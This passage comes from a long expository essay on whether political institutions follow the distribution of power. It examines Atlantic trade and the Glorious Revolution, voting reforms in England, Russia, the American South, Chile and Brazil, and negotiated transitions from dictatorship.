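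| Year | Atlantic traders compared with other countries | Dutch-length coast compared with no Atlantic coast |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | −0.42 | −0.27 |
| 1600 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1700 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 1750 | 0.32 | 1.06 |
| 1800 | 2.07 | 1.04 |
| 1850 | 2.96 | 0.94 |

The difference between traders and other countries is not statistically significant until 1800, more than a century after Parliament's victory in England. The study gives populous countries more weight, and France was the most populous of the five traders, so the French Revolution probably explains much of the late jump. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that French commercial interests helped force change there too, but they also class France as a country where the crown controlled much of the trade. The coastline estimates fit the theory better. They become significant in 1700, partly because Britain and the Netherlands have long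 coasts for their size.

The effect of Atlantic trade depended heavily on institutions before 1500. The estimates imply that between 1500 and 1800, an Atlantic trader that started with a score of 3 for limits on its ruler, as the Netherlands did, gained about 3.3 points more than one that started at 1. Its urban share also grew by 15.7 percentage points more. A trader that started at 1 gained no extra limits on its ruler from the trade. Weighting every country equally reduces the 3.3-point gap to 1.9. There are only five Atlantic traders, so this result is mostly a comparison of Britain and the Netherlands with the other three, and the eight observations of each country are not independent.

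The scores are open to question because Acemoglu and colleagues, who proposed the theory, assigned most of those before 1800 themselves, mainly from a historical encyclopedia edited by William Langer. They acknowledge that historians have since found that Spanish kings were less absolute than older accounts claimed and that Aragon and Catalonia differed from Castile. They also note that Poland's nobles tightly constrained its king while its merchants had little protection. An alternative score based on merchants' formal rights gave similar results.

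The circularity objection also applies here. The score measures *effective* authority, so it rises when a parliament becomes stronger in practice, even if no law has changed. A higher score alone therefore can't show that a shift in de facto power led to new formal rules.

### Who kept the profits

The English Parliament blocked many royal attempts to create trading monopolies, and individuals and small partnerships conducted most of the country's trade. The Portuguese crown held a monopoly on the spice trade with the East. Its navy also served as the merchant fleet, and all spices had to pass through the India House in Lisbon. The Spanish crown ran colonial trade through a House of Trade in Seville. In France, early Atlantic trade enriched some Protestant merchants, but the crown besieged their stronghold at La Rochelle and later outlawed their church. It also kept much of the overseas trade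 for itself.

The same opportunity therefore strengthened merchants in one country and the king in another, depending on the rules already in place. De jure power in 1500 helped determine who would have de facto power in 1640. The economist Brad DeLong, writing for Equitable Growth, calls the theory too simple rather than wrong. In his summary, the new wealth magnified small differences between Britain and Iberia. If the differences were small, a modest error in the early scores could matter a great deal.

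Atlantic profits were small compared with the economy but large compared with the cost of a war. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that English profits averaged about £40,000 a year in the last quarter of the sixteenth century, £200,000 in the first half of the seventeenth and £900,000 in its last quarter, all in 1600 prices. A soldier cost about £20 a year, so £200,000 would have paid for 10,000 men. Armies in the English Civil War usually had between 10,000 and 20,000. The Earl of Warwick, an opponent of the king, had made at least £50,000 in one year from privateering (attacking enemy ships with a government licence).

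Atlantic profits can help explain why the Dutch revolt succeeded, but not why it began. The Netherlands belonged to the Habsburg Empire, whose rulers taxed it heavily, and the main revolt began in 1572. The Dutch did not seek direct access to Asian and American trade until the 1590s. Older trade, especially with the Baltic, had already made Dutch merchants rich. Money mattered in the war, and the province of Holland's contribution rose from 960,000 guilders in 1579 to five million in 1599. By 1609 the new trade also affected which peace terms the Dutch would accept. Philip III of Spain offered them peace and independence if they withdrew from the East and West Indies, but too many of their leaders had invested in the Dutch East India Company to agree.

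### From the Civil War to 1689

Charles I dissolved the English Parliament in 1629 and governed without it, raising taxes it had not approved. In 1640 he had to recall Parliament because he needed about £300,000 for a war against Scotland. Civil war began in 1642. Parliament's side won and beheaded him in 1649, but the monarchy returned in 1660.

Most merchants supported Parliament in the Civil War, including many who held royal monopolies, although the theory predicts that monopolists would defend the king who protected them. Historians disagree about how much trade mattered. Some stress religion, others class conflict, and Conrad Russell saw the war as an attempt by the old aristocracy to recover lost power.

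James II, a Catholic, became king in 1685. His court knew that wealth was shifting. A memorandum that circulated there that year described trade as the greater part of the nation's wealth and advised the crown to adapt. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, argue that James responded by planning, with help from Josiah Child of the East India Company, a centralised overseas empire, which would have given him a growing income with little need for Parliament. If he had succeeded, trade might have strengthened the English crown as it had the Spanish and Portuguese crowns.

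Merchants and Mechanics' *Economic Ideology and the Glorious Revolution* (2018) recounts that by the summer of 1688 James had opponents across political and religious lines. In November the Dutch leader William of Orange landed in the west of England with an army. Rebellions broke out across the country and James lost his throne. In 1689 William and his wife Mary became joint monarchs, and Parliament issued a Declaration of Rights. These events are known as the Glorious Revolution.

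The merchants' loyalties fit the theory better this time. The East India Company, which held a royal monopoly, supported James. Traders who wanted to break into its business supported the revolution, as did most other merchants. They gave William perhaps £800,000, enough to pay for a sizeable army.

William's army still makes the result hard to interpret. If English merchants had become strong enough to control the crown, it is unclear why they needed a foreign invasion. Their money and the local rebellions helped, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the Dutch troops. Merchants also dominated Dutch politics, so trade may have contributed through the Dutch state too, in which case the balance of power within England was only part of the cause.

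### What changed after 1688

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, that the revolution solved the commitment problem that had made it hard for earlier kings to borrow. According to North and Weingast, the settlement of 1689 changed this in three ways:

- It gave Parliament a permanent role, so the king could no longer summon and dismiss it as he pleased.
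- It gave Parliament a central role in finance, including the right to audit spending.
- It limited the king's personal powers, placed them under the common law and made judges independent of him.

In this account, the new rules were self-enforcing because the settlement stated which acts would count as breaches, and a king who committed one could expect to lose his throne. Weingast later developed the same idea in his coordination theory of law.

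Pincus and Robinson agree that 1688 was a turning point but find very little new law in the settlement. The Declaration of Rights said only that parliaments "ought to be held frequently", though a statute from the reign of Edward III had already required one every year. Parliament had audited royal spending in the 1640s and again from 1667. It had abolished the main royal courts, including the Star Chamber, in 1641. The threat of removal was not new either, since James II's father, Charles I, had been executed in 1649. The only clear innovation was barring Catholics from the throne.

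Practice changed far more. Parliament met every year from 1689, and its sessions averaged 112 days, almost twice as long as under the restored monarchy. The average session up to 1714 passed more than twice as many statutes as before. Petitions to the House of Commons, many of them about trade, increased sharply, as did investment in roads and rivers.

Pincus and Robinson therefore call the revolution a change in de facto institutions that followed a shift in the balance of power. Old laws began to work because Parliament could now enforce them. The Fifteenth Amendment later began to work in Mississippi for a similar reason.

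But the line between de facto and de jure power is less clear than this suggests. English kings had long received customs revenue for life, and William wanted the same, but Parliament granted it to him for only four years. The historian Clayton Roberts argues that the crown's need for money, rather than any act of 1689, guaranteed frequent parliaments. Yet the four-year limit was itself a formal rule, and it was very effective because the grant expired automatically unless Parliament renewed it.

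### Borrowing costs and party conflict

North and Weingast expected the revolution to lower interest rates, because lenders would fear default less. The economic historian Gregory Clark found no sudden fall after 1688. He concluded that English property had been secure since at least 1600, and that none of the century's political upheavals affected productivity. Stephen Quinn argued that heavy government borrowing even raised interest rates for private borrowers.

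Pincus and Robinson think both sides were wrong to use interest rates as the test. If lenders believe a king may well default, they may refuse to lend him more at any interest rate. When they start to trust him, he can borrow more, but the rate need not fall. Pincus and Robinson point out that the Stuart kings could borrow little and that the government borrowed heavily after 1688.

This is a reasonable reply, but the quantity of debt is also an imperfect test. The debt series they present begins in 1690, so it shows the later growth but not the earlier level. England was also at war with France for most of the next quarter-century, which increased the government's need to borrow. Tax revenue per person rose quickly too, so lenders may have trusted the government because it had more money to repay them, regardless of the rules that bound the king.

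Pincus and Robinson also dispute the claim that the revolution made government more predictable. The Whigs and the Tories fought bitterly for control of Parliament, which was now stronger. Rebellions failed in 1692, 1694, 1696, 1704, 1708 and 1722, and a civil war broke out in 1715. When the Tories took office in 1710, Whig financiers refused to lend to the new government and set off an international financial crisis. Investors came to fear a sharp change of policy after every election.

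Pincus and Robinson argue that party ministries now made policy in place of the king's private advisers, and that the Whigs who dominated them had a programme for modernising the economy. On this view, the party in power mattered as well as the limits on the king, because a Tory Parliament with the same formal powers might have used them differently. Their evidence comes from one country that went through a revolution, a long war and a change of governing party at almost the same time, so it cannot separate the effects of the three.

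### Members of Parliament who bought shares

To find out whether trade changed anyone's politics, researchers need records of individuals rather than averages for whole countries. England would have the same trade figures and the same score for limits on the crown even if every overseas trader had backed Charles I and landowners had won the war without them. Members of Parliament lived under the same king and laws and faced the same crisis, so researchers can compare those who had money in overseas trade with those who did not.

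*Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes* (Jha 2015) uses data from 1,842 biographies. England's first joint-stock company, which sold shares to many investors, dates from 1552. A country gentleman who had never traded abroad could then buy a share in a voyage. The crown also took part, and Elizabeth I received half the proceeds when Francis Drake returned from sailing around the world in 1580.

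Shareholders might have differed from other members before they bought shares. Men who disliked royal control might have been keener to invest overseas, or richer men might have been more likely both to invest and to oppose the king. To address this, Jha used differences in when members became legally able to sign a binding share contract. Someone too young to sign when a company offered shares missed an opportunity that a slightly older man could take, for reasons unrelated to his opinions. The comparison can still mislead if men of different ages had different politics for other reasons, such as growing up under different kings.

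An earlier version, *Shares, Coalition Formation and Political Development*, found that shareholding was a major determinant of members' support for political reform. The effect appeared mainly among those with no previous overseas interests, according to a draft quoted by the economist Chris Blattman. These members had become allies of the merchants by investing alongside them. Jha also concludes that the conflict was about overseas interests, over which the king had wide legal discretion, rather than property at home. This fits the view that domestic property was fairly secure before 1688.

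Jha's findings help fill a gap in the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues, which does not explain when groups organise. Merchants alone were a minority in Parliament, even in the 1690s. Shares gave some landowners the same interest as merchants in limiting the king, so a larger coalition could form without any change in the country's total wealth. However, the findings concern what members wanted, and cannot show that their money or votes decided the war or that the limits they supported would last.

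### Slavery and the limits of the merchants' reforms

"Atlantic trade" in these studies includes colonial conquest and slavery. Acemoglu and colleagues count slave traders and colonial planters among the groups whose new wealth helped to limit the crown. English sugar colonies in the Caribbean grew from the 1640s, and English traders began to take over the Atlantic slave trade in the 1650s. Slavery therefore contributed little to the money that funded Parliament in the Civil War but much more to Atlantic fortunes by 1688.

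How much slavery and colonial trade contributed directly to European growth remains disputed. The historian Eric Williams argued that their profits were central to it. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the profits were too small and that much of the effect must have come through better institutions. They take an estimate of £5.6 million a year in British profits from trade with less developed regions in the late eighteenth century, and consider doubling it to match later research. If traders saved 13 percent of the doubled figure, the national average, they would have supplied about 14 percent of Britain's investment of £10.3 million. But this result depends heavily on the savings rate, and the profits look less small if rich merchants and planters saved more than average. At a rate of 30 percent, they would have supplied about a third of investment.

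The new security of property did not extend to enslaved people, because the law treated them as property. Wider access to trade could make matters worse for them. After 1688, petitioners campaigned against the Royal African Company's monopoly of the English slave trade, and William Pettigrew's "Free to Enslave" links their campaign to the growth of that trade. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves describe the new political institutions as oligarchic, because the institutions increased the power of rich merchants and landowners and did not protect everyone.

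### Venice, where the richest merchants closed the door

Venetian merchants had a similar rise much earlier. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) describes how long-distance trade enriched a broad group of them. In 1032 these merchants stopped the doge, the city's ruler, from in effect passing his office to his heirs, and in 1172 they established a parliament. They also developed new contracts such as the *colleganza*, in which an investor who stayed at home financed a travelling merchant and shared the profit. This allowed men with little money to become traders, and successful ones could become rich enough to challenge older families.

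Puga and Trefler report that, over almost four decades from 1297, a small group of very rich Venetian merchants made seats in parliament hereditary and restricted entry to the most profitable trade. These merchants had gained their power through open trade, then used it to shut others out. This resembles the iron law of oligarchy, although here some of those who had gained from open trade turned against the others.

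Like Jha, Puga and Trefler used evidence on named individuals. They compiled the names of 8,178 members of parliament and traced their families' use of the *colleganza* just before and after 1297. They also linked the families to 6,959 marriages between 1400 and 1599, and found that powerful families used marriage alliances to monopolise the galley trade. Inequality became extreme, and those who had been powerful before 1297 gained the most. Because the same families appear before and after the rules changed, we can see who benefited far more directly than we could from a score for the whole city.

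Venice also shows a weakness in measuring institutions by limits on the ruler. A doge controlled by a few families was still tightly constrained, so such a score would barely reflect that those families had closed parliament to everyone else. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that Venice had fairly good institutions but missed the growth of the Atlantic era because it lacked access to the ocean. The closure of parliament after 1297 may be another reason. In England, the landowners and merchants who controlled Parliament after 1689 also kept the vote from most of the population, and did not widen it substantially until the Reform Act of 1832.

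## Changes in the right to vote as tests of the theory

Voting reforms are unusually good tests of whether institutions follow power. The law changes on a known date, while wealth and weapons mostly stay in the same hands. If policy changes soon afterwards, a slow shift in wealth or force is an unlikely cause. Many reforms also apply only in some places, or reach some places earlier than others, so researchers can compare places with and without the reform.

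Whatever persuaded lawmakers to change the right to vote may also have changed policy, which weakens these tests. The reasons rulers grant the vote therefore matter as well as its effects.

### Riots and the English Reform Act

In Acemoglu and Robinson's franchise model, an elite that fears revolt extends the vote because nobody would believe a smaller promise. England's elite had good reason to fear revolt in 1830, when farm labourers, poor and hit by a bad harvest, burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these Swing riots to see whether they increased support for what became the Reform Act of 1832.

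The riots peaked between two general elections. In the first, held in the summer of 1830, the Whigs and Radicals, who favoured reform, won 42.9 percent of the seats in the average English constituency. Their reform bill survived a House of Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. The next election was in effect a referendum on the bill, and the reformers' share rose to 56.6 percent. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 constituencies and tested whether places with more riots elected more reformers, allowing for earlier voting, patronage and the local economy.

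Each additional riot was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by reformers. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which implies an increase of about 4.5 points, or a third of the total rise. Aidt and Franck put the share at about half, and their other methods give estimates two to five times as large. One uses travelling time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began, as an instrument, because rioting spread along the roads. Local riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, so they probably did not simply break out where people already favoured reform. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect either, which suggests that voters reacted to what they had seen for themselves.

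But the rioters were landless labourers, and the Reform Act did not give them the vote. The Whigs put down their riots by force. In the towns, the Act gave the vote to householders with property worth at least £10 a year. The electorate grew from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent. In the franchise model, the vote is a promise to the people who might revolt, but in England it went to other people, perhaps to stop radical leaders from joining forces with the poor. The evidence therefore supports the model's claim that threats bring reform, but not its explanation of why.

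The bill also faced obstacles besides the election. The House of Lords rejected it, and it became law only after further riots in the industrial towns and a promise from the king to create new lords if necessary. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied how members voted in the 302–301 division. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform mattered, and that some members backed the bill because their areas would gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence on members, but violence in the countryside did not. The Swing riots seem to have frightened nearby voters more than politicians in London.

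Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. However, evidence that reform follows unrest cannot test the franchise model's more surprising prediction, that people who can often threaten revolt are *less* likely to get the vote because the elite will have to keep paying them anyway.

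### Russia, where unrest brought fewer seats

Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs in 1861. Three years later he created the zemstvo, an elected local assembly that could raise taxes and pay for schools and healthcare. The law fixed how many seats in each district went to rural landowners, urban property owners and peasant communes. Peasants received 41 percent of the seats on average, but their share ranged from 15 to 69 percent across districts.

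Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, compared these shares with earlier unrest in 365 districts, measured as the proportion of years from 1851 to 1863 in which a chronicle recorded any peasant disturbance. Districts with more unrest gave peasants fewer seats. In a simple comparison, the difference between a fairly calm district and a fairly restless one is only about one percentage point. But the chronicle almost certainly missed many disturbances, which could hide much of the effect. Dower and colleagues therefore used the share of serfs in the population as an instrument for unrest, since former serfs rebelled more than other peasants. With this method, the same increase in unrest lowers the peasants' share from 48.3 to 38.5 percent.

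Serfdom may not be a clean instrument, because districts with many serfs probably also had more noble land, and seats depended partly on property. Dower and colleagues control for population, soil and distance from Moscow, but these controls may not capture all of the nobles' influence. A second instrument, how evenly a district was divided between religions, is almost unrelated to serfdom and gives similar but much less precise estimates.

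The result fits the franchise model and contradicts most rival theories, which predict that groups able to organise will win more. But a simpler explanation is that the government did not want people it feared to control local taxes. In Solikamskii, one of the most turbulent districts, officials gave landowning nobles more seats than there were eligible nobles. In two peaceful districts with similar numbers of nobles, they let peasants dominate the assembly.

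To test the model's mechanism, Dower and colleagues looked at school building. If the elite buys off people without representation, unrest should have increased school building most in districts without a zemstvo. Between 1860 and 1880, however, unrest was associated with fewer new schools in those districts, and the relationship was more negative than in districts with a zemstvo. Schools were only one kind of benefit, and many of the districts without a zemstvo were borderlands with different local governments. Even so, Dower and colleagues conclude that no existing model explains both findings.

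In both countries, fear of revolt contributed to reform. According to Dower and colleagues, Alexander argued in 1856 that the state should abolish serfdom before the peasants did so themselves. But both governments gave more of the new power to people they feared less: property owners in England and peaceful districts in Russia. People who threaten a government may therefore bring about a reform that mainly benefits others.

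### The American South from 1865 to 1965

Black men in the American South gained the vote because the North had won the Civil War. In 1867 Congress put ten of the defeated states under military commanders, who registered Black voters and supervised elections. During Reconstruction, about 2,000 Black men held public office. In *Do Black Politicians Matter?*, Trevon Logan (2020) estimated that each additional Black official raised a county's tax revenue by 20 cents per person, more than an hour's wage at the time. Black officials also helped narrow the literacy gap between Black and white residents. The effect on taxes disappeared when Reconstruction ended.

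These gains depended on federal enforcement. Under laws passed in 1870 and 1871, federal officials prosecuted members of the Ku Klux Klan, and President Grant suspended habeas corpus in part of South Carolina so that troops could hold suspects without trial. But in 1876 the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of men involved in a massacre of Black citizens at Colfax, Louisiana, partly on the grounds that the Fourteenth Amendment restrains states, not private individuals. In 1877 President Hayes withdrew the troops protecting the last Republican governments in the South. The federal government still had far more soldiers and money than any Southern state, but it was no longer willing to use them to protect these gains, so a measure of power based only on those resources would not show the change.

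Black men continued to vote in many places through the 1880s, despite violence and fraud. From about 1890, Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to exclude them by law. In Louisiana, which adopted a new constitution in 1898, the number of registered Black voters fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. In 1903, the Supreme Court refused to order the registration of a Black citizen of Alabama who had challenged similar rules. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that relief from such a political wrong had to come from the state or the political branches of the federal government.

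*Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012) compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, since states introduced the restrictions at different times. Poll taxes and literacy tests each reduced turnout by 8 to 22 percent. The number of teachers per child in Black schools fell by 10 to 23 percent, with no significant change in white schools. Naidu estimated that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 percent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 percent.

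Acemoglu and Robinson's invariance result implies that landowners had already cancelled the effect of the vote by other means, so taking it away by law should have changed little. Naidu's estimates suggest that Black votes still mattered in the 1880s. But the estimates also support the claim that people with de facto power rewrite the rules. The new laws made that power easier to use, because a registrar with a literacy test takes fewer resources than an armed band and works at every election. The estimates would overstate the laws' effect if the states that adopted them were also tightening control in other ways.

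### The Voting Rights Act from 1965 to 2026

Besides suspending literacy tests and sending federal examiners, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required states and counties with a history of restricting the vote to get approval from the Justice Department or a federal court in Washington before changing any voting rule. Without this requirement, called preclearance, officials could have replaced each banned device with a new one. For example, a county with a white majority could have switched to electing its whole board in a single countywide vote, which would have let white voters fill every seat.

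In *Valuing the Vote* (2014), Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington studied whether the Act also changed how states spent money. They compared counties with larger and smaller Black populations, both in Southern states that had used literacy tests and in Southern states that had not. After 1965, turnout and state funding both rose more in the heavily Black counties of the literacy-test states. Each 1 percent increase in turnout was associated with about 1 percent more state money. Other civil rights laws applied across the South, so they cannot easily explain this difference. However, county totals do not show how much of the money reached Black residents.

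Local elites lost control of registration to federal officials under the Voting Rights Act, but they kept their land. By then machines picked most of the South's cotton, so landowners had less need for cheap labour. This combination fits Acemoglu and Robinson's advice to reduce the elite's gains from power and the effectiveness of its methods at the same time. Because the two changes coincided, it is harder to know how much the Act would have achieved alone.

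In 1982 Congress extended Section 2 of the Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide, to cover rules with discriminatory effects as well as those with discriminatory aims (JURIST, *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling*, 2026). The Supreme Court has since weakened the Act. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) it struck down the formula that determined which places needed preclearance, so the requirement stopped working. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021) it made voting restrictions harder to challenge under Section 2.

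The next decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais*, concerned electoral maps. About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, but only one of its six congressional districts had a Black majority, according to The Advocate's *Samuel Alito justified a Supreme Court ruling that threatens majority-Black voting districts*. A federal judge held that this map probably violated Section 2, and the state drew a second majority-Black district. On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the new map was unconstitutional because the state had relied on race to draw it and Section 2 had not required the extra district.

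People who challenge a map under Section 2 must now meet three stricter requirements:

- They must produce an alternative map drawn without using race as a criterion. It must also meet all the state's legitimate aims, including its partisan ones.
- They must show that Black and white voters differ in ways that party loyalty cannot explain.
- They must focus on evidence of intentional discrimination today, since past discrimination now counts for much less.

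The majority reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment bans only intentional discrimination, so Congress cannot ban more than that under its power to enforce the amendment. It also cited great social change in the South. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan said that proving a discriminatory motive was "well-nigh impossible" and that the decision left Section 2 "all but dead-letter", as CBS News' *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case* reports.

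The *Callais* ruling almost immediately changed what states could do, although the distribution of wealth and force had stayed the same. Louisiana's governor suspended the state's House primaries so that legislators could draw a new map. In Mississippi, Black plaintiffs had won a case that was supposed to lead to special elections for the state supreme court under fairer maps, but *Callais* undid that victory, according to *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion 2026).

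Six Southern states redrew their congressional maps after the decision, but in four of them Republicans did not make the gains they expected in the November elections. The law professor Travis Crum, quoted by the news service of Washington University in St. Louis (WashU, 2026), attributes this partly to very high Black turnout. Crum, who filed a brief on the losing side of *Callais*, warns that nobody can know whether the turnout will last. *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally*, an analysis for NPR (Wang, 2026), reports that the number of Black members of the House will fall from 63 to 60. The largest fall on record was four, after the election of 1876. Shomari Figures, a Black Democrat, kept his seat in Alabama even though the legislature had redrawn his district to favour Republicans.

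This resembles the model of elite spending with the roles reversed, because the group that lost legal protection made a greater effort to organise, which the model assumes ordinary citizens cannot do. But Democrats also did well in other parts of the country, so it is unclear from the election how much of the result was a reaction to the ruling. Legislatures will draw new maps after the 2030 census, and Black voters would have to repeat the effort at each election to offset a lasting change in the law.

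### A secret ballot in Chile and voting machines in Brazil

Before 1958, Chile's political parties printed their own ballot papers. A landlord could give his workers the paper of the party he favored, take them to the polling station and check that they used it. Many workers were *inquilinos*, who lived on the estate and received a house and a plot of land as part of their pay. A worker who voted for another party could lose his job and his home.

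The economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson argue in *Land and Power* (2008) that landlords could control their workers' votes cheaply because the jobs they offered were better than anything else the workers could find. Landlords already had a reason to offer good terms, since workers who feared losing their jobs worked harder, and the same fear could also make them vote as the landlord wanted.

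In 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot, which voters received from electoral officials and marked in private. Centre and left-wing parties passed the reform while they had enough votes in Congress. Baland and Robinson compared the elections of 1957 and 1961 and found that right-wing parties did much better in places with more *inquilinos* before the reform, but that this difference disappeared afterwards. Landlords still owned the land and the workers' houses, but they could no longer see how anyone voted. In later work, Baland and Robinson found that land prices fell, as they would if buyers had been paying partly for the votes that came with an estate.

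Brazil gave people who could not read the right to vote in 1985, but the paper ballots used in legislative elections still required voters to write down a candidate's name or number, and officials rejected many ballots. The national electoral courts then introduced machines that let voters enter a number, see the candidate's photograph and confirm their choice.

In Brazil's 1998 election, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used electronic voting machines. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) compares municipalities just above and just below this limit, which should otherwise have been very similar. The machines raised the share of valid votes in state legislative elections by about 12 percentage points, mainly among less educated people.

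Fujiwara then compared states where the machines reached more voters in 1998 with states where they reached fewer, four years before the first state elections in which every municipality used them. Where more voters had machines, state governments shifted spending toward healthcare. Less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, while more educated mothers saw no such change. A general improvement in healthcare should have helped both groups, so this supports the view that newly effective votes changed policy. This comparison covers only 27 states, so its results are less certain than those from the comparison of municipalities.

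The authorities introduced the machines mainly to speed up counting and reduce fraud, so politicians who might have fought an open attempt to give poor voters more influence may have had little reason to oppose the machines.

### How far the law changed de facto power

The clearest evidence that a legal change can reduce de facto power comes from Chile. Baland and Robinson measured landlords' hold over workers by how many workers lived on estates, not by how those workers voted, so their test avoids the circularity objection. After the reform, the same landlords employed the same kind of workers but had lost a way to turn wealth into votes. This contradicts the claim that formal rules merely reflect de facto power.

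The effect of Chile's secret ballot does not refute Acemoglu and Robinson's wider framework, because in their model of elite spending a legal change can matter if it makes money or threats less effective. The secret ballot did this by preventing landlords from checking how the people they had paid voted. Landlords still had other kinds of power, though, and the ballot could not protect voters from the army, which overthrew the elected government in 1973.

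The successful reforms also had enforcers whom local elites could not easily control. Federal officials oversaw registration in Mississippi, and national electoral authorities ran elections in Chile and Brazil. A supporter of the power theory can reply that these enforcers acted only because power had shifted at the national level. In the United States, the civil rights movement could organise mass protests by 1965, and its campaign in Selma, Alabama, helped push Congress to act.

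But the civil rights movement's influence in Washington came partly from formal rules. Millions of Black Southerners had moved to Northern and Western states, where they could vote, and members of Congress from those states needed their support. Black voters in the North and West therefore helped bring about the federal action that restored the right to vote in the South.

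## Case studies of groups that negotiated guarantees before losing power

In a pacted transition, some rulers who expect to lose power negotiate guarantees before they give it up, and the next government inherits those guarantees as law. Local elites in Mississippi, by contrast, lost control of voter registration when Congress bypassed them and changed the law.

Like any side losing power, these rulers face a commitment problem. Their opponents will promise them safety to get them out, but may prosecute them once they take office themselves. Albertus and Menaldo argue in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* that old elites turn to the law because their de facto power will fade. Acemoglu and colleagues give the same reason for Pinochet's new constitution.

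They usually ask for some of the following:

- *Amnesty.* Turkey's 1982 constitution barred any prosecution of the generals who had just ruled the country. The article lasted until 2010.
- *Reserved or appointed seats.* Myanmar's army gave itself a quarter of the seats in parliament.
- *Vetoes.* A requirement of two-thirds of the votes to amend the constitution lets a minority block changes. Myanmar's army chose a quarter of the seats because that was enough to stop any amendment.
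- *Property clauses.* These protect land and firms that the old elite acquired while it ruled.
- *Control of the army.* The 1957 constitution of Honduras let the armed forces choose their own chief and keep the president away from their budget.

Each of these guarantees favours a group whose power is about to shrink. If institutions follow the distribution of power, the guarantees should fail once that group can no longer defend them.

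### The theory of pacts

In *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter argued that transitions begin with a split inside the regime. Hardliners want to keep the dictatorship, while softliners think it will eventually need some approval from voters. A pact is an agreement among a few leaders, often partly secret, that protects each one's vital interests. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought the opposition must not threaten the property of business owners or the survival of the armed forces as an institution. They acknowledged that pacts use undemocratic means to reach democracy, since a handful of people decide what voters may not change.

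In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski modeled the problem as a game between reformers in the regime and moderates in the opposition, each of whom must choose an ally. The first number in each cell is the outcome's rank for reformers and the second is its rank for moderates, with 4 as the best.

| | Moderates side with radicals | Moderates side with reformers |
|---|---|---|
| Reformers side with hardliners | Dictatorship survives unchanged (2, 1) | Dictatorship survives with concessions (4, 2) |
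| Reformers side with moderates | Democracy without guarantees (1, 4) | Democracy with guarantees (3, 3) |

With these rankings, reformers do better by siding with the hardliners whatever the moderates do, so the dictatorship survives with a few concessions. For a pact to be stable, reformers have to prefer democracy with guarantees to a softer dictatorship, perhaps because they expect to win votes. Moderates also have to prefer democracy with guarantees to democracy without them. Otherwise they would abandon the reformers once the reformers broke with the hardliners. Moderates could have that preference because they fear a coup or the radicals on their own side.

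In *Dilemmas of Democratization in Latin America* (1990), Terry Lynn Karl warned that pacts can produce a "frozen" democracy, in which the bargain that made elections possible also blocks later social and economic reform. In Colombia, for example, the Liberals and Conservatives shut out everyone else by agreeing to alternate in the presidency and share public offices equally for sixteen years from 1958. Przeworski also worried that pacts could become cartels of insiders. In *The Political Economy of Liberal Democracy* (2020), Mukand and Rodrik model transitions as settlements between an elite that cares mostly about property and a majority that cares mostly about political rights. Minorities with neither wealth nor numbers have little to bargain with, so their civil rights tend to go unprotected.

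Defenders of pacts can reply that the alternative may have been continued dictatorship or civil war, which would not have been more equal.

### Chile: appointed senators and a general in command

Chile's 1980 constitution scheduled a plebiscite for 1988 on giving General Pinochet eight more years in office. He expected to win and had not planned the constitution as a way to leave power, but he lost by about 55 percent to 43. The government and the opposition then negotiated amendments, which voters approved in 1989, but the constitution's main guarantees remained.

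One of the guarantees in Chile was a group of nine appointed senators, several of them former military commanders. The centre-left coalition won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats in 1989, but the appointed senators gave the right a majority of 25 to 22. The electoral system also helped the right. Every district had two seats, and a coalition won both only if it got at least twice as many votes as the runner-up. In a two-way race, 34 percent of the vote therefore won as many seats as 66 percent. Albertus and Menaldo note that this suited the right, which usually polled between a third and a half. Most constitutional changes needed three-fifths or two-thirds of each chamber, so the right could use the seats it gained from these rules to block changes to them.

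At first, Pinochet could back the legal guarantees with force, because he could remain army commander until 1998 and no president could dismiss him. In 1990 and 1993, he put troops on alert while officials were looking into army payments to his son. He retired on schedule in 1998 and became a senator for life, but that October British police arrested him in London on a Spanish warrant. He died in 2006 without having been convicted.

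By 2005 Chile's right had less reason to defend the appointed Senate seats, because the former presidents and officials who would fill them now came from centre-left governments. The two sides agreed to abolish the seats and to let presidents dismiss military commanders. Congress replaced the electoral system in 2015.

The amnesty that Pinochet's government decreed in 1978 gradually lost its effect without any agreement or repeal. From the late 1990s, judges increasingly refused to apply it, partly on the grounds that a disappearance was a kidnapping that had never ended and so fell outside the period the amnesty covered. The amended constitution survived, including its strong protection of private property. Voters rejected a left-wing replacement in 2022 and a right-wing one in 2023, so by then its survival no longer depended only on the old regime's vetoes.

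### Poland: reserved seats that lost their value in months

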